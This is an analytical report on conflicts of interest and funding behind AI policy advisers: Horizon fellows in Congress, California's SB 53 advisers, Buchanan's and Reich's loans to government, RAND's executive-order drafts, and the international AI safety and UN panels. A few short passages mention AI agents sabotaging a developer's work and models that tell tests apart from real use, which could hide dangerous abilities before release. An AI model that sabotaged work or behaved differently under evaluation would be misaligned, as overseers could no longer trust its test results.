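Open Philanthropy was also linked to Anthropic through the company's board. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance and policy, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. As a director, however, he had duties to it.

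It is also unclear which rules would have helped Anthropic. Raji argued that licensing would entrench the largest companies, since few others could afford to comply. Levine replied that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden those companies and spare start-ups and independent researchers, whose systems were less dangerous. Both could be right, since a start-up that never builds such a model would avoid the cost, while one trying to catch up with Anthropic would have to pay it from a much smaller budget. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it. So a fellow who supported licensing was not following Anthropic's stated position.

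A fellow would serve the donor's financial interest only if a clause the fellow drafted passed Congress, raised Anthropic's value and so increased the charity's wealth. The fellow would gain only if some of that money later reached Horizon or another employer in the same network. This is a remote reward for someone on a one-year placement. A fellow who hopes to work for an organisation that Open Philanthropy funds has a more immediate reason to stay on good terms with the funder. Sincere agreement with the funder probably matters more than either incentive.

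The federal conflict-of-interest statute would apply to little of this. It does not cover a fellow in a Senate office, and in an agency it treats an employer's financial interests as the employee's own, but not those of the employer's donors. Moskovitz's investment is a good reason to disclose who pays a fellow and to examine the fellow's work, but it is not evidence that any fellow did something wrong.

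### Judging industry money by the same test

Zwetsloot and Levine told Politico that other groups also fund technology fellows in Congress, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society. AAAS has placed AI fellows in Congress with money from technology companies, including Google and Microsoft. Horizon has itself made recent grants to AAAS and TechCongress, according to Impala, a database of nonprofits, so these comparisons are not fully independent of Horizon.

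Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, proposed a strict test. Fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests, and should not draft laws or educate lawmakers on topics where their funder could gain. Horizon's AI fellows fail this test if it also covers Horizon's own funder, Open Philanthropy, which has long had aims for AI policy. Since July 2026, its successor, Coefficient Giving, has had a managing director who oversees both its US AI policy work and its government relations (*Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). AI fellows paid for by Google or Microsoft fail more clearly, because the rules they work on could directly affect their funders' profits.

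Stretton described Horizon's fellows as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress", a description that fits company-funded fellows better than philanthropic ones. His test would also rule out many older programmes, including the fellowship whose design TechCongress copied, which brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill with money from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity. Private funders rarely pay for expertise on subjects they do not care about, so under his test Congress would have to pay for most fellows itself or do without them.

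The usual defence of these programmes is that an independent nonprofit selects the fellow and the host directs the work. If that defence holds for Horizon, it also holds for AAAS, provided AAAS's donors keep the same distance. Critics who think company money compromises an AAAS fellow should explain why Moskovitz's investment does not matter. The two kinds of funding still differ. Rival companies that fund the same programme may cancel out each other's particular aims, but they all want low compliance costs. A philanthropy has less to gain commercially, but a host may be less sceptical of its views because they seem disinterested.

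David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a more modest request than Stretton, asking for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Congress could apply this equally by publishing every fellow's host, subjects and original donors, including those behind donor-advised funds. It could also bar fellows from working on provisions that mainly affect one of their donors. These rules would preserve most of the expertise and would at least let readers of a bill find out who had helped pay for its drafting.

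### How to tell whether a fellow changed policy

Fellows' influence is difficult to measure because offices and fellows choose each other. A senator who already cares about AI is more likely to want an AI fellow and to introduce an AI bill, so the two will occur together even if the fellow changes nothing. Knowing what a fellow worked on also does not show whether she changed the outcome. A TechCongress fellow told Roll Call that she had helped write a report on competition in digital markets, but her office might have reached the same conclusions without her.

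Horizon's matching process could allow a better comparison. Most fellows receive several offers and accept one, so they turn some offices down. Researchers could compare the bills, amendments and hearing questions of those offices with those of the offices the fellows joined, before and after the placement. The comparison would be imperfect because fellows may pick the offices with the most ambitious plans, and 15 congressional placements would be too few to detect a modest effect.

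Drafts of a bill and the emails about them would show more directly what a fellow proposed and what the senator wanted beforehand. Outsiders can request such records from federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act does not cover Congress.

Researchers would also have to distinguish between fellows improving a senator's own policy and fellows changing the office's priorities. A fellow might improve a policy by correcting a definition so that a bill does what its sponsor intended. Changing priorities would include, for example, a case where the office drops a bill on discrimination because the fellow thinks extinction is more important. Only this second kind of influence supports the critics' case, and even then the senator may have been persuaded by good arguments.

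Neither Politico nor the Examiner cited a study that made such a comparison. Founders Pledge assessed Horizon by interviewing fellows and people in the policy world, and found that fellows were positive about the programme's effect on their careers. It thought it was too early to judge even those career effects confidently, and it did not measure effects on policy. Horizon's own figures cover placements and careers. The claims that fellows redirected American AI policy and that they improved it are therefore both unproven.

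An office without a fellow may get its advice from companies instead. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes how company-sponsored briefings fill the gap when staff lack technical knowledge. It reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying last year and Google $16.5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. Zwetsloot has said that permanent in-house experts would be better than fellows, partly because offices need them to withstand corporate lobbying. Permanent staff would remove the problem of outside pay, but Congress would have to fund them.

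### California's AI science advisers

State governments face a similar shortage. Legislators in 48 states have introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026, by Transformer's count. California has already passed a law on the most advanced models, and two of its agencies have borrowed experts to help carry it out.

The nonprofit California Council on Science and Technology (CCST, 2026) announced its AI Science Residency Program on 7 July 2026. The first two advisers had started in June. Michael Chen works at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and reports to Matthew Sage, commander of the state's cybersecurity centre. Justin Norman, a machine learning engineer who has held technical posts in the Defense Department and in industry, advises the California Department of Technology.

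Their duties closely match the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). The law requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. Large developers must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. Chen advises on both subjects, including the danger that AI agents could sabotage a developer's work. He will also help prepare response plans.

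Norman advises on whether the law's definitions and thresholds still fit the technology, and contributes to recommendations for the Legislature. As passed, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Changing either number could bring a company under the law or exempt it. Norman cannot change them himself, but his advice could matter a good deal to companies near either threshold.

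Chen previously worked at the testing nonprofit METR, where he advised leading AI developers on how to assess, reduce and disclose catastrophic risks, and helped review one developer's report on sabotage by AI agents. This experience is excellent preparation for reading the reports Cal OES now receives, but he may have to judge a company's use of methods he recommended to it. He could find it hard to conclude that those methods were inadequate, even with no money at stake. Having a second person review the companies he advised would solve much of this problem.

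In its announcement of the AI residency, CCST names no funder and gives no conflict-of-interest rules for the advisers. CCST says that it formally employs them and places them through a memorandum of understanding with each agency, and that this ensures "an independent scientific perspective". An outside employer can protect an adviser from a superior who dislikes a finding, but it also makes the adviser dependent on whoever funds that employer. The claim of independence is hard to assess until the public knows who the funder is. The memoranda may well contain conflict-of-interest rules, and if they do, publishing them would answer much of the question.

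### How the two designs differ

Horizon chooses a cohort first, then helps its members find hosts, whereas CCST recruited for particular roles in two agencies. Sage said that CCST's recruitment had met his office's needs. Recruiting for an agency's needs gives the nonprofit less control over which subjects receive expert help. Horizon's fellows have more freedom to choose their offices, which probably makes the programme more attractive but lets their own priorities affect which offices get expert help.

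CCST also has a stronger claim to a public mandate than Horizon, which began as a project of a private funder. The California Legislature voted unanimously in 1988 to establish CCST, and its main fellowship has placed more than 200 scientists with doctorates in state government over 17 years. But a mandate to supply scientific advice does not extend to every donor CCST may accept. CCST's model for the wider residency programme, the president's science adviser, offers limited reassurance as a precedent because that adviser works for the government and usually also directs the White House science office, a post that requires Senate confirmation.

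The California advisers may need stricter conflict rules than most congressional fellows. A Senate fellow helps with bills that many other people will read and amend in public before they become law. Chen works on confidential reports from a few companies, under a law already in force, so outsiders are much less likely to notice a mistake or a bias.

### Authority, interests and control

A Horizon fellow's authority comes from the member of Congress, committee or agency that accepts the placement. In California, the two agencies authorised the advisers' roles through their agreements with CCST. Donors have no authority under either arrangement to set the government's priorities.

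Horizon pays its fellows, and about 40% of the grant money it received from 2022 to 2024 came openly from Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropies. Fellows may also hope for later jobs in the network those philanthropies support. CCST pays the Californian advisers but does not name the source of the money in its announcement.

Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows, and CCST has named its advisers and Chen's supervisor and described the advisers' duties. Voters can hold a senator responsible for a fellow's work, but they can rarely tell which parts of a bill the fellow wrote. Hosts can decline to renew a placement, although many hire the fellow instead.

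## Loaned staff and think tanks in the Biden White House

Ben Buchanan joined the White House on loan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. He helped to shape the Biden administration's controls on chip exports and its October 2023 executive order on AI. Horizon pays its fellows' salaries itself, but the government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's. RAND, a much larger think tank that also had Open Philanthropy grants, reportedly supplied draft text for the executive order. Outsiders can work out who employed, paid and directed Buchanan, but not how much of the order RAND wrote.

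### Buchanan's loan from Georgetown

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. According to a biography from ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, he was a senior civil servant with positions at the National Security Council and the White House science office. While there, he used an IPA assignment to bring in Buchanan, who directed CSET's CyberAI project. The Washington Examiner obtained documents about the loan under the Freedom of Information Act and reported on them in April 2026, about five years after the two men joined the administration.

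Before the loan, Georgetown employed and directed Buchanan, and Open Philanthropy's grants supported his centre. During the loan, Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. The White House directed his work. Matheny assigned him to help craft AI policy, and Buchanan says he answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff.

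Someone on this kind of loan remains an employee of the home organisation for most purposes but counts as a federal employee under many ethics laws, according to *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), an audit by GAO, Congress's watchdog agency. Buchanan therefore had to stay out of matters that would affect Georgetown's finances, but not those that would affect only its donors.

Matheny left to become president of RAND in July 2022, according to U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). Buchanan stayed and became the main AI adviser to Bruce Reed, a senior aide to Biden. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), a talk about his time at the US AI Safety Institute, Reich called Buchanan one of the executive order's "chief architects". So Matheny chose Buchanan but no longer had any authority over him when the administration announced its main chip controls in October 2022 or when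 Biden signed the order a year later.

### Who bore the cost of his salary

Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, but taxpayers covered Buchanan's pay because the government reimbursed Georgetown every month. Georgetown, or a donor behind it, advanced a few weeks' pay at most. If the university had paid Buchanan out of Open Philanthropy's money and never recovered it, critics could fairly have said that a donor was paying a White House adviser.

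Reimbursement did not remove all of Buchanan's ties to Open Philanthropy, whose grants had built the centre where he worked and might have paid for the job he could return to. But he would have had much the same history with the donor, and perhaps the same hope of returning, if he had resigned from Georgetown and taken an ordinary federal salary. The better criticism is that Matheny recruited him from the centre Matheny had founded, without an open competition, so nobody can say whether a candidate from outside that circle would have been better.

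The Examiner also linked the loan to Anthropic, in which Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested. Its evidence was that Buchanan helped restrict chip exports to China and that Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep the restrictions. This shows that Anthropic supported the policy, not that the company or its investor caused it. Open Philanthropy had also begun funding CSET two years before Anthropic existed. The Examiner acknowledged that the ties did not mean donors had dictated anyone's opinions.

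Buchanan replied that he had taken leave from his professorship and "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules". He pointed out that Congress had passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in technical academics, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. This answers the charge that he worked for someone other than the president well, but it doesn't explain why the White House looked for its expert at CSET. Matheny would be the person to explain that. The Examiner asked RAND for his comments but reported none.

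### Senator Cruz's letters to four agencies

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had raised the wider issue in July 2024 in letters to the Commerce and Transportation departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation, Axios reported. In the letter to Commerce, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he noted that agencies had completed every action the executive order required within 180 days but had hired only 150 people into AI roles. He asked who had done the work and suggested that borrowed staff might have done it.

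Cruz's question was reasonable, but the numbers are weak evidence for his answer. He listed other ways for agencies to meet the deadlines, such as pausing projects or giving existing employees more duties. The order's more than 100 actions also include many reports and guidelines that ordinary civil servants could write.

Cruz then claimed that large AI companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside". He relied partly on a press report that Moskovitz was paying, through the IPA programme, for fellows in AI roles at the National Security Council and two departments. This charge fits Horizon's fellows better than Buchanan. Even for the fellows, Cruz needed further evidence that the grants served the industry's wishes, because Moskovitz is a philanthropist with a stake in one AI company.

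His other example was stronger because, unlike in Buchanan's case, an investor's money did help cover the salaries of people working on government policy. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had invested heavily in AI companies, and his philanthropic initiative, Schmidt Futures, indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff while he worked at the White House science office. Aidinoff later became the office's chief of staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, relays these findings from Politico and describes similar arrangements for other staff in the office.

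The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, described the programme as a way to hire with "zero transparency", because agencies need not report assignments to OPM, the federal personnel office. This is only partly right, since federal rules require them to report whenever OPM asks. OPM could therefore end much of the secrecy without a new law.

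Cruz asked Commerce for a list of everyone working there under the IPA or a similar programme, with each person's title, office and AI duties, and a copy of the written agreement. This was the most useful part of his letter because the agreements state how the two sides divide the costs, so they would have shown whether a donor could be paying. Publishing such lists routinely would also protect people like Buchanan from false accusations about their pay.

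### What auditors found

According to GAO's *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program* (1989), agencies first used the programme mainly to send their own employees to state and local governments, but since 1975 they have mostly used it to bring university staff into federal work.

GAO's 2022 audit covered the Defense and Energy departments, NASA and the General Services Administration, which manages federal property and purchasing. GAO reviewed 53 loan agreements and interviewed officials. Borrowed staff made up less than 1% of each agency's civilian workforce. The Energy Department borrowed 70 people in five years. But their numbers are a poor measure of their importance. One borrowed manager at the Pentagon's research agency ran AI programmes that officials credited with major advances in voice recognition.

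Agencies usually found these people through existing partnerships or personal contacts instead of advertising, so Matheny's choice of a former colleague was ordinary practice. Officials valued the speed, and a scientist who already knows the field may well know who is best. But people outside the network never get the chance to apply, and that matters more when the job is making policy than when it is building a robot.

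The agencies usually reimbursed all or most of a borrowed expert's salary, so Buchanan's terms were not unusual either. The Energy Department asked lending institutions to cover at least 15% and saved about $230,000 on seven loans. NASA tried a similar rule in 2008 but dropped it two years later because most of the universities it worked with could not afford to share the cost.

All four agencies told GAO that they checked borrowed staff for conflicts of interest the same way they checked permanent employees. They assigned each person a supervisor but did no formal performance reviews, which the law did not require. NASA let some borrowed managers assess and reward federal employees, although OPM officials said the rules did not allow this. OPM had not made the limit clear in its written guidance, which it agreed to correct.

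GAO's most serious finding was that OPM did not know how often agencies used the programme. OPM officials said they had not needed to review the programme, partly because their database showed little use. But GAO found that the database was incomplete and inaccurate, so it could not support that conclusion. OPM still declined to collect more data, arguing that new reporting requirements would be burdensome, according to Federal Times' *Why aren’t more agencies using the personnel mobility program?*. A simple public list of a few hundred loans a year would be a small burden.

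Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, found problems at other agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General reported weaknesses in the agency's paperwork in *EPA Needs to Strengthen Controls Over Required Documentation and Tracking* (2020), and GAO adds that the agency could not accurately say how many of its employees were on assignment at any time. In 2017, the National Science Foundation's inspector general concluded that the foundation needed better conflict-of-interest controls for borrowed staff.

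The case most like Buchanan's was at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which borrowed a senior adviser to its secretary. It shows that even full reimbursement doesn't ensure a loan is properly managed if nobody checks the bills. HUD's Office of Inspector General found that the department had used more than $620,000 from the wrong accounts to pay the adviser, and had paid more than the loan agreement allowed. A wider audit by the same office concluded that the department had not negotiated, carried out or managed its agreements effectively.

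In 2012 the Energy Department's contractor-run laboratories had more than 165 employees on loan to federal agencies, at an estimated cost of over $23 million. Reimbursements covered almost $9 million of this, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Audit of Contractor Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignments* (2014).

These audits mostly dealt with money and records. GAO did not examine the White House or whether borrowed staff had favoured their employers' donors, so its findings neither support nor refute Cruz's main charge, though they do show that nobody in government has the records to test it.

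### Rob Reich's leave from Stanford

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, joined the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024, on the same day as Paul Christiano. As senior adviser, he was to lead its work with civil society organisations, so that the institute would hear from others besides companies and technical experts. NIST's *Robert Reich* (2024) describes him as on public service leave from Stanford.

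Stanford financed the arrangement. Reich said that the university had loaned him to the government during his sabbatical, and that one of his "chief qualifications" was costing the government nothing. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* (2024), the university's Scholars in Service programme made the leave possible "in part". Sabbatical pay presumably covered much of the rest, but Stanford has not published the breakdown or said whose donations support the programme.

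The remark about his qualifications was partly a joke, but the pressure it describes was real. Congress had not funded the institute, which Reich said had to hire with "couch change" left in the Commerce Department's budget. An agency that short of money will favour experts whose employers can afford to lend them for free. NASA's experience suggests that many universities can't, so experts lent for free tend to come from rich ones.

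Reich's loan also ended partly for reasons unrelated to the government's needs. He left on 17 January 2025, shortly before the change of administration. He had thought seriously about staying, but he wanted to spend the rest of his sabbatical on other projects before he returned to teaching, and he was unsure what would happen to the institute. An employee on a federal salary could have faced the same uncertainty, but would not have had a university calendar limiting how long they could stay.

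Reich relied much more on outside money than Buchanan did, and probably had much less influence on policy. He coordinated discussions for a body with no regulatory powers, while Buchanan helped to write rules for the whole government. An adviser's duties matter at least as much as who pays the salary, so Reich's funding alone does not make his the more worrying case. An outside salary is a bigger problem when the adviser can help decide matters in which the payer has an interest. Reich himself, who has long written about philanthropy, found it "rather strange" that American law lets outside organisations pay for people to work full time in government.

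### RAND and the October 2023 executive order

CSET influenced the White House partly by supplying people, while RAND is best known in this dispute for supplying text. The main public account of RAND's role is Cruz's September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), which draws heavily on a December 2023 Politico investigation.

According to Cruz, Matheny acknowledged a few days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Politico reported that a senior RAND scientist and several colleagues had provided "substantial" written drafts, mainly for section 4. RAND's spokesperson said more modestly that it had provided initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. These drafts and recommendations might be the same documents, since a recommendation can take the form of proposed wording.

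Section 4 contained the order's main provisions on the most advanced models. It required NIST to develop safety standards. Companies had to report their training plans and safety test results to the government if they were building "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable systems that could also pose serious security risks. Companies that acquired very large computing clusters had to report those too. RAND was therefore advising on rules that would affect every leading American developer.

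Cruz also pointed out that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made six policy recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, and argued that the order Biden signed six weeks later adopted all of them. The match suggests that RAND and the White House had similar ideas, but it can't show who influenced whom. RAND may have persuaded the White House, or Alstott may have recommended measures he knew officials were already drafting. Some of the ideas were also common by then. Leading AI companies had promised the White House that summer to have their models tested before release.

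People from the same small circle worked on both sides of the exchange. Buchanan helped design the order inside the White House, and the head of RAND had brought him into government. Nothing public shows that Buchanan handled RAND's drafts. If he did, he was well qualified to judge them but less likely than a stranger to question their assumptions.

### RAND's funding and other ties

According to Cruz, Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $16 million in 2023 for work on the potential risks of advanced AI. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) puts the figure at $15.5 million, so Cruz probably rounded it. RAND takes in several hundred million dollars a year, mostly from the federal government, and could easily survive without these grants. Its AI programme, whose staff worked on the order, might struggle without them.

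Matheny's position at Anthropic was a more direct conflict. Like Christiano, he was one of the first five members of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and he served on it while RAND was advising on the order. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they have a duty to care about its future, and section 4 would apply to it. Anthropic says he stepped down in December 2023, so Cruz's description of him as a current member in September 2024 was out of date.

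Some of Cruz's other links are weaker. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", but its funding comes from Moskovitz and his wife, not from Anthropic or OpenAI. He also named Tasha McCauley, who worked part time for RAND while she sat on OpenAI's board. She left the board after she and other directors tried to remove the company's chief executive, so she is unlikely to have been serving its commercial interests. Cruz also offered no evidence that she had worked on the order.

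Cruz also accused RAND of supporting online censorship. His evidence included government contracts for research on disinformation, which is very different from removing people's posts. The accusation distracted from his better question about what exactly RAND had written for the White House.

### The House Science Committee's letter

By late 2023 RAND also stood to receive money for carrying out the policy it had helped draft. NIST planned to fund outside research for its new AI Safety Institute, and DailyAI reported that RAND was one of two intended recipients. On 14 December, leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, to ask how it would award and oversee such funding.

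Six members signed the letter. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) lists them: the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and the leaders of two subcommittees from each party. They supported NIST's work on AI but worried that it might fund organisations whose research would not be transparent, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023). This complaint was narrower and better supported than Cruz's. It didn't require proof that anyone had captured federal policy, because a public agency should be able to explain how it chooses who receives public money.

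The combination of roles was a problem in itself. Section 4 gave NIST new duties, which created a need for research that RAND could be paid to do. Federal contracting rules generally stop a company that wrote the specifications for a purchase from competing to supply it, but they don't apply to research grants or to unpaid help with an executive order. RAND may have been one of the few organisations able to do the work, but an open competition with published scores would have been the way to show that.

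### Why drafts are hard to trace

Outside influence is easier to trace through a named official than through the text of an executive order. Buchanan had a post, an employer and a written loan agreement, and journalists eventually obtained documents that showed who had paid him. An executive order carries only the president's signature, and several offices will have edited it, so readers can't tell from the text whether a sentence came from a think tank or a civil servant. Influence can also consist of leaving an option out of a draft, which nobody can detect by reading the final text.

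The usual disclosure laws cover little of this. RAND is a private organisation, so the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover its files. The act applies to the White House science office but not to the president's closest staff. The public can begin to request Biden's presidential records in January 2030, five years after he left office, and some confidential advice may stay closed for longer. Lobbying law covers attempts to influence executive orders, but it exempts specific information that an official requests, orally or in writing. A think tank that answers a White House request may therefore have nothing to register.

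Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had worked on the order. He also asked for a list of meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024). These answers would identify the people involved, but not show whether they changed the order's wording. The best evidence of that would be RAND's dated drafts, compared with the White House's versions from before and after it received them.

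Specific details would be better evidence of outside authorship than general ideas. Many people wanted developers to report on powerful models, so finding that proposal in a RAND draft would prove little. But the order also set a reporting threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training. If that number appeared in an outside draft before it appeared in any government version, the outside author very probably supplied it.

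This kind of disclosure has a precedent. Since 1993 an executive order has required the White House office that reviews regulations to keep a public log of its contacts with outsiders about them. The White House could similarly publish the outside drafts it received for an executive order once the president had signed it, along with who requested, wrote and paid for each one. Waiting until the order was signed would let officials consider bad ideas in private, and including rejected drafts would show whether one organisation's proposals were adopted unusually often. The published record would not cover telephone calls or ideas that a borrowed adviser brought from a former employer, but the public would no longer depend on leaks to learn that a think tank had written part of an order.

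### Authority, interests and control

Matheny, a federal official, authorised Buchanan's role, and the Commerce Department authorised Reich's. The White House could properly ask RAND for drafts, and Biden's signature gave the final text its authority. But no public document records who made the request or what it covered.

Taxpayers paid Buchanan's salary, Stanford paid Reich's, and RAND received money from the federal government and Open Philanthropy. Buchanan and Reich could return to their university posts. RAND stood to gain influence and possibly a research grant, and its president also had duties at Anthropic.

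Either side could have ended the two staff loans at any time, and the next president revoked the order. Congress could ask about all three arrangements, but it had no public list of loaned staff and no record of outside drafts to check the answers against.

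## International and European expert panels on AI

Few researchers have as many ways of reaching governments as Yoshua Bengio, though he cannot make decisions for any of them. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs a United Nations panel on AI, and sits on a panel that helps the European Union enforce its AI law. He previously advised Britain's taskforce. The report and the UN panel can only inform governments, but the EU panel can also make a regulator consider a case within two weeks. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests for information that included questions from the EU panel's members. All three bodies name their experts, and much of their procedure is public, so their influence is easier to trace than that of the drafts RAND gave the White House.

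### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

The report grew out of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain commissioned Bengio to write it and based the secretariat in its AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government (2025). The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The participating countries have agreed that Britain will supply the secretariat until they find a permanent international home for the report. Staff of Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, now share the work.

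The chair has a great deal of control. Under the rules for the first report, given in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), he chooses the writers and senior advisers, with advice from the secretariat, and has the final decision on the report's scope and wording. The writers should come from a range of backgrounds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a somewhat more collective arrangement for the second report, in which the writing team "jointly had full discretion over its content" under the chair's leadership, though he still has ultimate responsibility. The team has over 30 members, and more than 100 experts contributed in all.

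Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each of the 30 countries invited to the Bletchley summit can nominate a member, as can the EU, the UN and the OECD. The nominees comment on drafts and promote the findings in their own countries, but they do not vote on the text. Many are officials. In July 2025 the members included a lawyer from the US Commerce Department and an adviser from the EU's AI Office, as well as Sony's chief technology officer and university professors, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The United States is not among the nominating countries listed in the 2026 edition, although that list may be incomplete.

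When panel members disagree, the chair and the secretariat first look for wording that everyone can accept. If they fail, the chair decides. Members then see a near-final version. Those who still object to a passage, including government nominees, can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix but cannot remove the passage.

When the UK government published these rules, it cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, as an inspiration. The IPCC gives governments much more control. They approve its summary for policymakers line by line, so any of them can try to weaken a sentence, but they then find it hard to disown the result. Bengio's method is quicker and better protects the text from being weakened, but governments have not committed themselves to the conclusions.

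Companies also see the text before publication. Outside specialists review early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to the governments' nominees, the senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The industry reviewers in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies know things about their own models that nobody else does, but they also have an interest in how the report describes them. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate". Publishing the comments and the writers' replies, as the IPCC does, would let outsiders check whether a company had persuaded the writers to drop an accurate statement.

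### Why it makes no recommendations

The 2024 rules require the report to be neutral on policy and to make no recommendations. One likely reason is that China, the EU and the United States disagree about how to regulate AI but could all nominate experts to a purely scientific exercise. Leaving out recommendations also makes the report's influence easier to justify. Researchers can estimate how likely a harm is, but elected leaders are better placed to judge how much their country should give up to avoid it, given its values and other needs.

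Bengio and colleagues say they want to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues do not say which mistake is worse.

The report can't be completely neutral, though, because someone has to choose its subjects. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise with the most capable AI. It leaves out bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. A minister who reads only the new edition will learn a lot about weapons and loss of control and little about discrimination, even though nobody has advised her to prioritize the first two.

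### A worked example: biological weapons

Experts disagree about how much AI would help someone without scientific training make a biological weapon. A model can explain a procedure, but sceptics argue that the hard part is practical laboratory skill. Bengio and colleagues write that AI's scientific progress has "heightened concerns" about this kind of misuse. They report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 after tests "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

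"Could not rule out" does not mean that a model has helped anyone, or even that it probably would. Suppose a company asks ten novices to carry out a harmless laboratory task, about as hard as the dangerous one, with a model's help, and all ten fail. If the true success rate were 26%, this would still happen about one time in twenty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so by the usual statistical standard the company cannot exclude a success rate of up to 26%. Excluding a rate as low as 1% would take about 300 participants, all of them failing. Few companies would run a trial that large before every release, so they will often be unable to rule the danger out, even for a fairly harmless model.

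The report also warns against relying too much on reassuring test results, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and a dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed before release.

A government could reasonably conclude from the passage that the question is open, that much of the evidence comes from companies' tests of their own products, and that the extra safeguards were largely voluntary. It might then require independent tests or fund larger trials. It might also tighten checks on firms that sell synthetic DNA, which would be useful even if AI turned out to add little to the danger. A government that put more weight on AI's benefits for medicine could read the same passage and decide to wait for the trials. A minister could not accurately cite the passage to claim that scientists had found AI models capable of producing bioweapons, or that they had found no risk.

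### The UN panel and the vote on its members

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and a wider remit, covering AI's opportunities and social effects as well as its risks. The General Assembly created it in August 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres picked the members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, writes Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre. They serve in a personal capacity until February 2029 and must produce an annual report. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

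Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. Disclosure matters here because people from companies and governments can serve, but it helps outsiders only if the UN publishes the declarations.

In February 2026 the General Assembly approved Guterres's list as a whole by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

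The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to try to regulate or stifle AI. The panel has no formal powers over companies or states, so the objection fails if it is about those powers. It is stronger as a concern about influence, because states that want international rules on AI will certainly cite the panel's findings.

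Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, who, according to Ukraine's representative, helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine abstained because the vote was on the whole list and it could not reject one person.

Britain urged the panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish what they agreed. The founding resolution had left these procedures open. Governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. But they wanted to limit UN staff to administrative support so that officials would not steer the content.

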